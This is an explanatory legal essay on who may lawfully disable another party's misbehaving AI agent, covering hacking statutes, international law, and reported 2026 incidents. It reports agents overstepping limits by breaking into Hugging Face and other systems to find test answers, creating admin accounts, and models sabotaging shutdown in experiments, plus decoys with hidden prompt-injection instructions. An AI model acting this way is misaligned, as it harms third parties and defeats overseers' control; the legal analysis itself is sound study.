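# Legal authority to disable another party's misbehaving AI agent

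## What does disabling another party's AI agent involve, and which laws govern it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little or no step-by-step human direction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) distinguishes ordinary language models, which produce content when a user requests it, from agents, which can plan and complete long tasks using outside tools. A rogue agent is one that acts outside what the party running it intended or can control. The term implies nothing about motive or consciousness.

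A rogue agent can harm people who have never dealt with its operator. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A victim of such an intrusion will want to disable the agent, which may mean blocking it, suspending its accounts or computing power, halting its process or deleting it. The victim can take some of these steps on its own systems, but others require accessing someone else's computer, possibly in another country, and good reasons alone do not make that access lawful.

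### The parties, and why they are in different countries

The developer trains the model the agent runs on. The operator is the person, firm or state body that sets the agent running. The hosting company owns and rents out the computers the agent runs on, often knowing little about what its customers do with them. The host state is the state where those computers are located. The victim is the party the agent harms. Lawyers call the victim's state the injured state if another state has breached an international obligation owed to it. One firm can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, was both developer and operator of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

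The parties are often in different countries because of how engineers build agents. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, distinguishes the model from the program around it. To send an email, the model only outputs a request, and the program, which has access to the email account, sends the message. The model and the program usually run on servers belonging to different firms, and some deployments involve more than two firms. A company in one country can therefore run its program on a rented server in a second country and call a model in a third, and the agent can reach machines almost anywhere on the internet. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that harm from agents acting online crosses borders easily.

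Control over the agent is just as scattered. Perez lists six places where someone could halt it: the model, the program's connections to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the underlying processors, and the power supply. The model provider typically controls the model and its servers. The operator controls the connections to tools, and either the operator or the cloud company controls the program's server. None of these parties can be sure of stopping the agent completely. If the provider stops the model from answering, the program may still carry out instructions already issued. If the cloud company shuts down the server, the program can start again elsewhere. Halting the agent at any of the six places also doesn't recall messages or payments already sent.

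Before anyone can disable an agent, they have to find it. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a hopeful scenario, in which a rogue system occupies a few data centres that the authorities can locate and switch off. It also describes a much worse one, in which many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and could be effectively impossible to track down.

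### Six measures, in order of intrusiveness

A victim's mildest option is to block the agent on the victim's own network by refusing its traffic, locking the accounts it has taken over, or disconnecting the machines it has reached. The victim is dealing with its own property, and the operator ordinarily has no right to a connection, so blocking affects no one else's rights, except occasionally those of innocent users whose traffic comes from the same address. However, the agent may find another route in, and it remains free to harm people on other networks.

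Another way to disable an agent is to cut off its accounts. To use a service, the agent's program needs credentials, meaning passwords and digital keys, and often needs someone to pay for the model or the computing power. The firm that issued a credential can revoke it, and a payment company can freeze the money. Perez thinks a halt should be imposed on the program because it is conventional software, so closing an account works on it whatever the model produces. Closing an account affects the operator's contract with the supplier and may interrupt legitimate work running under the same account. Only the supplier can close the account, so the victim cannot do it alone.

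Asking the operator or the hosting company to stop the agent infringes no one's rights, because it is only a request. An operator that halts its own agent is controlling its own property, but a hosting company that halts it is interfering with a paying customer's program and data, relying on a stranger's report. The company may face a claim from that customer if the stranger was mistaken or lying.

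A victim could try telling the agent itself to stop. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger adopted the owner's display name and the agent obeyed him, wiping its files, handing over its administrator rights and switching itself off. But in experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez also cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The test scenarios were artificial, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but it is enough to make telling an agent to stop a poor safeguard. A command that works only because the sender impersonates the owner also looks much like breaking in.

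A court order replaces the missing consent with public authority. It can compel an unwilling operator or hosting company to act, overriding the operator's control of its property and the hosting company's freedom to decide for itself. As safeguards, a judge reviews the evidence, usually before anything happens, and the people affected can normally contest the order then or soon afterwards. This process takes time, and the order binds only those within the court's reach, which may not include a company whose servers are abroad.

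Entering the other party's machine to halt or delete the agent is a much bigger step. This is called hack-back when a victim does it without permission. It affects the operator's control over its software and data, the hosting company's property, possibly the data of other customers on the same hardware, and, when the machine is abroad, the host state's authority over what happens on its territory. A suspended process can be resumed if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but deletion may be permanent and may destroy the records showing what the agent did and who was running it.

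Finally, a responder might disrupt networks the agent shares with others, by cutting a region's connections or taking down a widely used service. Most of the people who lose service will have nothing to do with the agent. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a *Texas Law Review* essay on the international law of cyber operations, gives the example of a state shutting down foreign infrastructure that a larger region relies on for communications. More extreme versions belong to disaster planning. In a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Vermeer examined last-resort measures with global reach that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice, and found significant limitations and risks in every one. These measures include a "hunter-killer" AI designed to destroy the rogue, as Vox reported in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026).

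### Domestic law: who had permission?

The law that matters most depends on who is acting. Domestic law, the law of a particular country, governs firms and individuals, and its central rule for them is the ban on unauthorised access to computers. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* notes that such access is an offence under both civil and criminal law in the United States, and many other countries have similar statutes. The owner of a damaged machine could also sue under tort law, which covers civil claims for harm.

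Because the ban depends on permission, it affects the six measures very differently. A victim that blocks traffic on its own network, or a supplier that closes an account on its own service, is using a system it already has the right to control. A court order supplies authority that the owner withheld. Hack-back has neither the owner's permission nor a court's, so it is the kind of conduct the ban describes, and a victim who tries it needs a defence or exception.

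It is less clear that the ban covers the rogue agent's own intrusion. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law assumes a human being who intended the break-in. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted by eNCA, says of the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done it, but that the law treats an agent's break-in very differently, "at least for now". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in liability for the harm agents do, especially for the model's developer. The statute may therefore apply more clearly to an engineer who hacks back than to the operator of the rogue agent, because the engineer intends to break into the operator's server, while the operator may not have intended any break-in.

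Domestic law also differs between countries. If the victim is in one country and the server in another, each country may apply its own statute to the same act, and an exception in the victim's country does not protect the person who disabled the agent from prosecution in the server's country.

### International law: did the state breach an obligation, and if so is there an excuse?

International law governs relations between states and, as Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, observes, does not directly bind companies. A private engineer who hacks into a foreign server may therefore commit a crime in that country without breaching any duty that one state owes another. If a government agency does the same, its state is answerable to the state where the server is located. Even if a parliament has authorised its cyber agency to enter foreign computers, the entry may still be wrongful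 towards the other country, because domestic law does not determine whether an act breaches international law.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out the general rules for such disputes in the Articles on State Responsibility, which it adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but judges use them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), which reprints them with the Commission's commentary, counts 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts, tribunals and similar bodies referred to the Articles or their drafts. The Articles cover what happens after a breach, while other rules, such as those on sovereignty, determine what states owe one another and therefore whether entering a foreign server is a breach.

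The first question is whether the act breaches an obligation that the acting state owes to another state. If it does not, the act is lawful, and a lawful but unfriendly act is called retorsion. The Commission's examples are restrictions on diplomatic relations, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. The Czech Republic's statement on how international law applies to cyber operations adds visa restrictions and curbs on imports or exports, provided that no specific obligation forbids them.

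Some forms of retorsion are technical. The online cyber law toolkit of the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, mentions using honeypots (decoy systems) to observe an adversary on one's own network. The Netherlands, in a statement also collected by the CCDCOE, would allow a state to cut another state's access to servers on its own territory, unless the two have a treaty on mutual access. New Zealand's 2020 statement adds that a state may always respond to another state's malicious cyber activity with retorsion, whether or not that activity was unlawful. This ought to help with rogue agents, since a state can act without first proving that anyone broke international law. But retorsion covers only what the responding state was already free to do, so it cannot make it lawful to alter a computer in another country.

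If the act does breach an obligation, the acting state needs a circumstance precluding wrongfulness: a situation, recognised by the Articles, that shields a state from responsibility for conduct that would otherwise be wrongful. There are six:

- consent, where the affected state has agreed to the act
- self-defence
- countermeasures, which respond to another state's earlier breach
- force majeure, where an irresistible or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply
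- distress, where the person acting has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care
- necessity, which concerns a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest

Consent is the simplest justification, but it must be valid, and it covers only the conduct the state agreed to. A host state that lets foreign specialists suspend an agent's process on a server in its territory has not agreed to let them delete the process or search neighbouring machines.

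An excuse of this sort leaves the underlying duty in place. In 1997, the International Court of Justice ruled on Hungary's abandonment of dams on the Danube that it had promised by treaty to help build. The court held that necessity, even if established, would only have excused Hungary from responsibility for breaching the treaty, and that its duty would have revived as soon as the necessity ended. The Commission's commentary describes such excuses as "a shield rather than a sword". On that reasoning, a state with a good excuse for entering a foreign server to stop an agent gains no lasting right to be there.

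Relying on one of the six circumstances also shifts the burden of proof. A state that alleges a breach must in principle prove it, but the state relying on the circumstance must justify its own conduct. It may have to do so more than once, because a response can be lawful towards one state and still breach an obligation owed to another, as *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* points out. This is a real possibility when both states depend on the same cables or data centres.

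### The water utility case

A firm in State A runs an AI agent on servers it rents in State B. The agent has got into the controls of a water utility in State C. In about six hours, the water supply to 400,000 people will fail. The firm does not answer, and the hosting company will act only on a court order.

The firm is the operator, State B is the host state, and the utility is the immediate victim. The harm occurs in State C, which would be the injured state if another state had breached an obligation owed to it. The facts do not depend on who developed the model.

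Requests have already failed, and the six hours limit the remaining options. The utility can try to block the agent, but the agent is inside the controls of a physical plant, and Perez warns that stopping an industrial process abruptly can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. Stopping the agent also may not bring the water back. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent takes down a country's desalination plants, and capacity returns only over days after someone halts the agent. Suppliers could suspend the agent's accounts if anyone can work out which ones it uses. A judge could issue the order the hosting company wants, but only if the judge's orders bind that company and the judge can act in time.

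If an engineer at the utility, acting privately, breaks into the server in State B and halts the agent, the main legal risk comes from computer misuse law, especially State B's. If State C's cyber agency does the same, State B can also bring a complaint against State C itself. State C must then show either that it breached no obligation to State B or that one of the six circumstances covers its conduct.

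## How were the rogue agents of 2026 stopped, and who stopped them?

Unlike in the water utility case, nobody knew in July 2026 whose agents were doing the damage. Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, removed a group of agents from its systems without knowing who was running them. Six days later, OpenAI began halting the tests that had produced those agents, without knowing that the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

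### Hugging Face: the sequence of events

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measure how well AI models can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to do so. Agents built on two of its models went into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its later forensic timeline, and an OpenAI technical report. Times are in UTC.

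| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an earlier ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 9 July | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | The agents obtain their first data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | The agents take the last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, having reported it to law enforcement |
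| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03; responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so in public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

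Published dates for the start of the attack differ, mostly because they measure different things. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including those on a third party's machine before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf both date the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July. The agents were therefore inside for about 58 hours at most. Most of their actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

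The date Hugging Face detected the intrusion is less certain than the date the attack ended, which is based on recovered logs. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which would ordinarily mean Monday the 13th or later. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on the 13th, detection would fall on the 11th, the day the agents got in. Hugging Face may have used "earlier this week" loosely, or the newspaper may have counted from the entry rather than the detection.

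### Who cut the agents off

Hugging Face probably stopped the attack. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents "detected and stopped the activity on their infrastructure", and a company under criticism has little reason to give another company that credit. Forlini's timeline instead describes OpenAI's models as ending the attack on 13 July, which suggests that they left on their own.

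Hugging Face closed the flaw the agents had used, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. It did all of this on its own systems, so it didn't have to know whose agents they were.

It also didn't disable them. OpenAI kept running ExploitGym for six more days, and by 19 July agents in its test environment were taking control of parts of the company's own infrastructure, which set off the alert. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and by the next day they had blocked all new ones. They also deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

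Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the computers, employed the people who had built the model and needed no one's consent, yet it still took ten days from halting the first test to shutting down the last known copy.

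### How OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it said it did not know which model was behind it. The attacker might have been misusing a commercial model or running a freely downloadable one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had suspected a "frontier lab", one of the firms building the most advanced models, because the agent was so sophisticated (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). That was a good guess, but it did not identify the lab.

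OpenAI had read the announcement by 17 July and contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, almost by accident. OpenAI's responders were going through files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and found passwords and keys belonging to Hugging Face users. When they asked Hugging Face to replace these, it answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

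Each company had part of the evidence, and they established the source only after talking to each other. This was nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face, seven days after their last recovered action and four days after the public announcement.

OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI replied that Reuters had made several errors but did not say what they were. OpenAI's own technical report later confirmed most of Reuters' sequence of events. OpenAI had detected strange behaviour on its own network on 19 July but saw no connection with Hugging Face at the time.

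The police played almost no visible part in the response. Hugging Face reported a crime by an unknown attacker. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, who could not establish when the bureau had learned of the attack. Neither company credits law enforcement with stopping or tracing the agents.

### The machine in the middle

The agents attacked Hugging Face through a third party's system rather than directly from OpenAI's computers. The system was an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm, was running on Modal's platform. Modal says that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, and that nobody compromised the platform itself.

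Hugging Face's forensic summary mentions that the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine during its "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion. Those logs made it possible to reconstruct the attack. The summary doesn't explain how Hugging Face obtained them. If Modal's customer handed them over, Hugging Face had consent. If Hugging Face's engineers went in and took them, they entered a bystander's computer, and the agents' earlier intrusion would not obviously have made that lawful.

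This is the closest anyone in the Hugging Face case is known to have come to hack-back, and the computer involved was not the operator's. If Hugging Face, or a government agency helping it, had disabled the machine the attack was coming from, it would have shut down the application of a Modal customer who had no part in the tests. The agents would have lost a machine to work from, but OpenAI's tests would have continued, and the agents might have found another route.

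OpenAI's review found that the agents had used accounts on four outside services during the attack. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. In late July OpenAI said it was still notifying the owners of those services.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

On 24 September, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had got past access controls and reached "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

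The earlier dates are less firmly established than those in the Hugging Face case. On this timeline, the entry occurred on 18 June, OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, and OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September. If these dates are right, the entry went unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI then waited another 30 before telling the government. During those 30 days only OpenAI was in a position to act, because the government did not know about the intrusion and so could not close the gap, check its other systems or preserve evidence.

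OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that show hold-ups in Canberra. Going by these dates, the public heard about the breach two weeks after the government did.

Albanese called the hack unacceptable and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He conveyed "extreme concern" and questioned how long the company had taken to notify Australia, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). He also ordered a forensic investigation. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised too. Albanese described the incident in a speech at the United Nations, where he reportedly complained about a company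 rather than accusing another state of breaking international law.

### Intrusions the victims missed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's briefing on the incidents, notes that two of the three had not detected anything (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet.

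A legal right to disable the agent would not have helped those two organisations, because they didn't know the agent existed. They learned of it because Anthropic chose to search its files and report what it found. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have searched much later or not at all.

Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff.

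CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI agents had already hijacked users' accounts at Hugging Face as early as May and tested the site for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's technical report confirms that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month, in what the company describes as unrelated research. The report adds that an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around the same time.

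### What authority did anyone use?

Hugging Face and OpenAI each acted on systems they already controlled. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser, but neither company's account describes an outsider entering OpenAI's systems uninvited or mentions a court order. No state appears to have invoked countermeasures, necessity or self-defence to justify a response, or to have claimed that the United States was responsible for what an American company's agents had done.

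Nobody is known to have tried to disable someone else's agent in these incidents, so they are weak evidence on whether a victim may lawfully do so. The lack of attempts does not show agreement that such action is forbidden, because neither Hugging Face nor Australia had a reason to test the law. Hugging Face could end its emergency by securing its own machines. Australia seems to have heard about the intrusion only months later, when there was probably no agent left to disable.

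Security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. For a week after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that they had. A government that wanted to respond on 14 July would have had logs, a machine belonging to a Modal customer, and a suspicion about frontier labs, but would not have known which company or state was responsible.

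OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents and several chances to do so before they reached Hugging Face. It let the test run continue after the alert on 27 June. On 5 July its responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how much the agents were coordinating.

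OpenAI now plans to decide in advance who inside the company may pause or terminate a misbehaving system, and which warning signs must be reported to more senior staff. This addresses a weakness, but it is a promise about the company's own procedures and gives a victim no power to make the company act.

The timing is also discouraging for the water utility. Hugging Face had contained the damage long before anyone identified the source, and the agents were mostly looking for test answers. The utility has only six hours, and OpenAI needed nearly that long on 19 July just to get from an alert on its own network to the first halted test.

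## What may a private firm do to stop an agent that is harming it?

A private firm has wide freedom to act against an agent on its own systems, but almost none on somebody else's server, even if the attack is plainly coming from that server. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents without asking anyone's permission because almost all of the work took place on its own systems.

### Blocks, traps and closed accounts

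On its own network, a victim needs no special authority to refuse the agent's traffic, cancel passwords and keys, or unplug machines.

A firm can also set traps. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built decoy services containing hidden instructions for any language model that attacked them. Some instructions kept the attacking agent busy without letting it make progress. Others led it to open a connection through which the defender could take over the attacker's own machine. The decoys worked in more than 95% of trials. Wasting an agent's time on a decoy is probably lawful. Taking over the attacker's machine is hack-back, even if the agent opened the connection.

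If the agent uses an account with the firm, the firm can normally close that account under its terms of service, which typically ban attempts to bypass security. Any objection from the operator would be a contract dispute. Terms bind only people who have accepted them, so they are little help against an agent that got in through a software flaw.

### What suppliers' contracts allow

Hosting companies and model providers, unlike the victim, can suspend the customer running a harmful agent, because the customer agreed to this in advance. Amazon Web Services reserves the right in its standard customer agreement to suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to any third party. Google Cloud's standard terms normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage rules, but Google can suspend the account at once for some reasons,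 such as a threat to its own network. OpenAI's terms for individual users allow it to cut off anyone whose use could cause harm to others. Halting an agent under a clause like these isn't hacking, because the company is acting on its own machines with its customer's prior agreement.

These clauses give suppliers a power but no duty to use it. The victim is not a party to the contract, so it usually cannot enforce it. A supplier that fears that a report is mistaken or malicious may prefer to wait for a court order, as the hosting company did in the water utility case.

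A victim can make it easier for the supplier to agree by sending the server's address, exact times and log extracts, which the supplier can check against its own records. It can also ask for suspension instead of deletion, and offer to cover the supplier's losses if the report is wrong. If it can identify the model the agent uses, it should contact the model provider too, though Hugging Face could not identify the model.

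### Amazon v. Perplexity: who accesses a computer when an agent acts?

Some site owners who block agents also want their refusal of access to have legal effect. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled on how much legal effect such a refusal has under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute.

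Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to send the label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. The following March, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, though she thought the question was close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

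Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same appeal court considered a company that accessed Facebook with passwords that Facebook users had willingly shared. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised.

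The appeal court nevertheless lifted the injunction on 4 August. Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its servers without authorisation, and the claim failed because Perplexity had not accessed them. The user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, but Perplexity's own servers never did. The assistant could not count as accessing them on Perplexity's behalf, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that, however advanced the assistant might be, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon.

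The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, ordinary users might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity access Amazon's store. California's hacking statute covers more kinds of access, but Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason.

*Power Ventures* remains good law. The court distinguished it because the earlier judges had assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission. A site owner's refusal can therefore still make access unauthorised under the CFAA, but only when the person refused is the one accessing the site. Amazon had sent its letter to a company that, in the court's view, wasn't accessing anything.

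A firm may still be able to enforce a refusal of access through contract. In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In another dispute, the company hiQ collected data from LinkedIn's public profiles. Ropes & Gray recount that LinkedIn failed to establish that this broke the CFAA, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The law professor Eric Goldman points out, in comments on McCarthy's post, that it is less clear whether Amazon could bring a hacking claim against the users themselves.

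The ruling is narrow. It was a preliminary assessment of Amazon's chances of winning, and the court expressly left tort claims open. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon petitioned for reconsideration, arguing that the decision had "degraded website owners' ability" to set terms for powerful agents. The court rejected the petition on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

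Unlike Comet, a rogue agent on a rented server connects to the victim's machines directly, and no user has asked it to go there. Ropes & Gray think a direct connection might lead to a different result. But if the agent is only a tool, a prosecutor still has to find a person who *intentionally* gained access, and the operator may not have intended to. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins were probably not CFAA offences, partly for this reason. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), thinks a criminal case would require at least recklessness.

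The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) is more confident that the statute applies. It relies on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the court held that the prosecution had to prove that Morris intended the access, but not the damage. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas an operator that believed its agents could not leave a test environment did not intend the access.

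A refusal can also notify the operator that its agent is breaking in. If the operator then leaves the agent running, it will find it much harder to call the next break-in unintended. The victim may also have a civil claim that doesn't depend on intent. Legal experts cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most lawsuits to allege negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and say such harm becomes easier to foresee with each incident. However, a lawsuit won't stop the agent immediately.

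### Why halting the agent on someone else's server is an offence

Suppose the victim's engineer finds the server, logs in with a password recovered from the agent's traffic, and halts the agent's process. The table compares how the main offences in the CFAA and the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 apply to the engineer and to the operator.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Engineer who halts the agent | Operator who intended no break-in |
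|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA: obtaining information | Intentional access to a protected computer without authorisation, which yields information | Guilty on these facts: the engineer logs in deliberately and reads the list of running programs | Doubtful, because nobody intended the access |
| CFAA: causing damage | Knowingly sending code or a command, and intentionally causing damage without authorisation | Guilty on these facts: stopping the program is the purpose of the command | Doubtful, because nobody intended the damage |
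| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer perform a function in order to gain access, knowing that the access is unauthorised | Guilty on these facts | Probably not guilty |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | An act the person knows to be unauthorised, with intent to impair a computer or program, or recklessness about doing so | Guilty on these facts | Probably not guilty |

The American definitions are broad. A "protected computer" is practically any machine connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce or communications. "Damage" includes any impairment to the availability of a program, so halting a process counts even if the engineer deletes nothing and the operator can restart it a minute later.

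None of these offences requires malice or a wish for gain, and none has an exception for computers that are being used to attack someone. The engineer knew the server was somebody else's and meant to stop a program running on it. Whether the operator also committed a crime is a separate question that depends on what the operator knew and intended.

Ballard Spahr also cites *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), which shows that a claim requires little hostility. Porsche sent a software update to its customers' cars, and the update caused unintended damage. In a preliminary ruling on the allegations, a federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. An engineer who deliberately stops a stranger's program has a weaker argument for lack of intent than a manufacturer updating its own product.

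British law has a similar gap concerning the operator. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that the Computer Misuse Act does not expressly cover an agent that attacks without its operator intending it. Recklessness in section 3 concerns the harm an intentional act may cause, so it would not seem to cover an operator who did not know the agent would act against another computer at all.

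In 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a British security consultant, under section 1 and fined him £400, although it accepted that he had meant no harm. He had given money through a website collecting for victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, then began to suspect that the site was fraudulent and tested it by trying to reach directories he had no permission to see. He did far less than an engineer who enters a server and shuts a program down.

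The US Justice Department advises victims of cyber incidents not to access or damage a system that appears to be involved in the attack, though prosecutors can decline to charge a sympathetic victim. The operator could also sue under the CFAA if its losses, including the cost of investigating the intrusion, reached $5,000.

### "Defensive measures" under the 2015 Act

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 seems at first to permit more. It allows a private firm, despite any other law, to operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on another organisation's systems with that organisation's written consent. A defensive measure detects, prevents or mitigates a security threat or weakness.

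The definition excludes any measure that destroys, disables or substantially harms a system or data belonging to someone who has not consented, or that provides unauthorised access to that system or data. Halting an agent on the operator's server involves unauthorised access and disables a program, so the permission does not cover it.

A stopgap measure keeps the Act in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the Act lapsed, firms could still block agents on their own networks, which the CFAA never prohibited, but they would lose some legal protection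 for sharing information about an agent with other companies. That protection matters because OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the July agents only by comparing what each had found.

### Consent, defence of property and necessity

Valid permission is the safest answer to a charge of unauthorised access, but it can be hard to tell whose permission counts. On a rented server, the agent's operator controls the software and data, while the hosting company controls the machine. Permission from one party may not be enough if another objects. In *Power Ventures*, the permission of Facebook's users did not protect Power once Facebook had refused. A victim with only the hosting company's agreement would therefore do better to let that company's staff halt the agent under its contract with its customer.

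An agent's apparent consent gives the engineer very little legal protection. If an agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, then the engineer is not authorised to use a password just because the agent handed it over, in the same way that a burglar does not have permission to enter just because a lock is faulty.

A firm might make the more ambitious argument that it was defending its property. The common law lets people use reasonable force to stop someone interfering with their land or goods, and the firm could say that halting an attacking program is equivalent. Two American law professors, Eugene Volokh and Orin Kerr, debated this in 2012. Volokh thought courts might read the traditional defence into the CFAA, while Kerr thought they should not. Kerr's view fits the statute better, because Congress wrote an explicit exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies but none for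 victims. The computer a victim enters may also belong to someone who has attacked nobody.

English statute law offers even less. The Computer Misuse Act has no defence for someone who acts to protect property in immediate need of protection. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 does, but under that Act, altering a computer's contents counts as damage only if it impairs the machine's physical condition.

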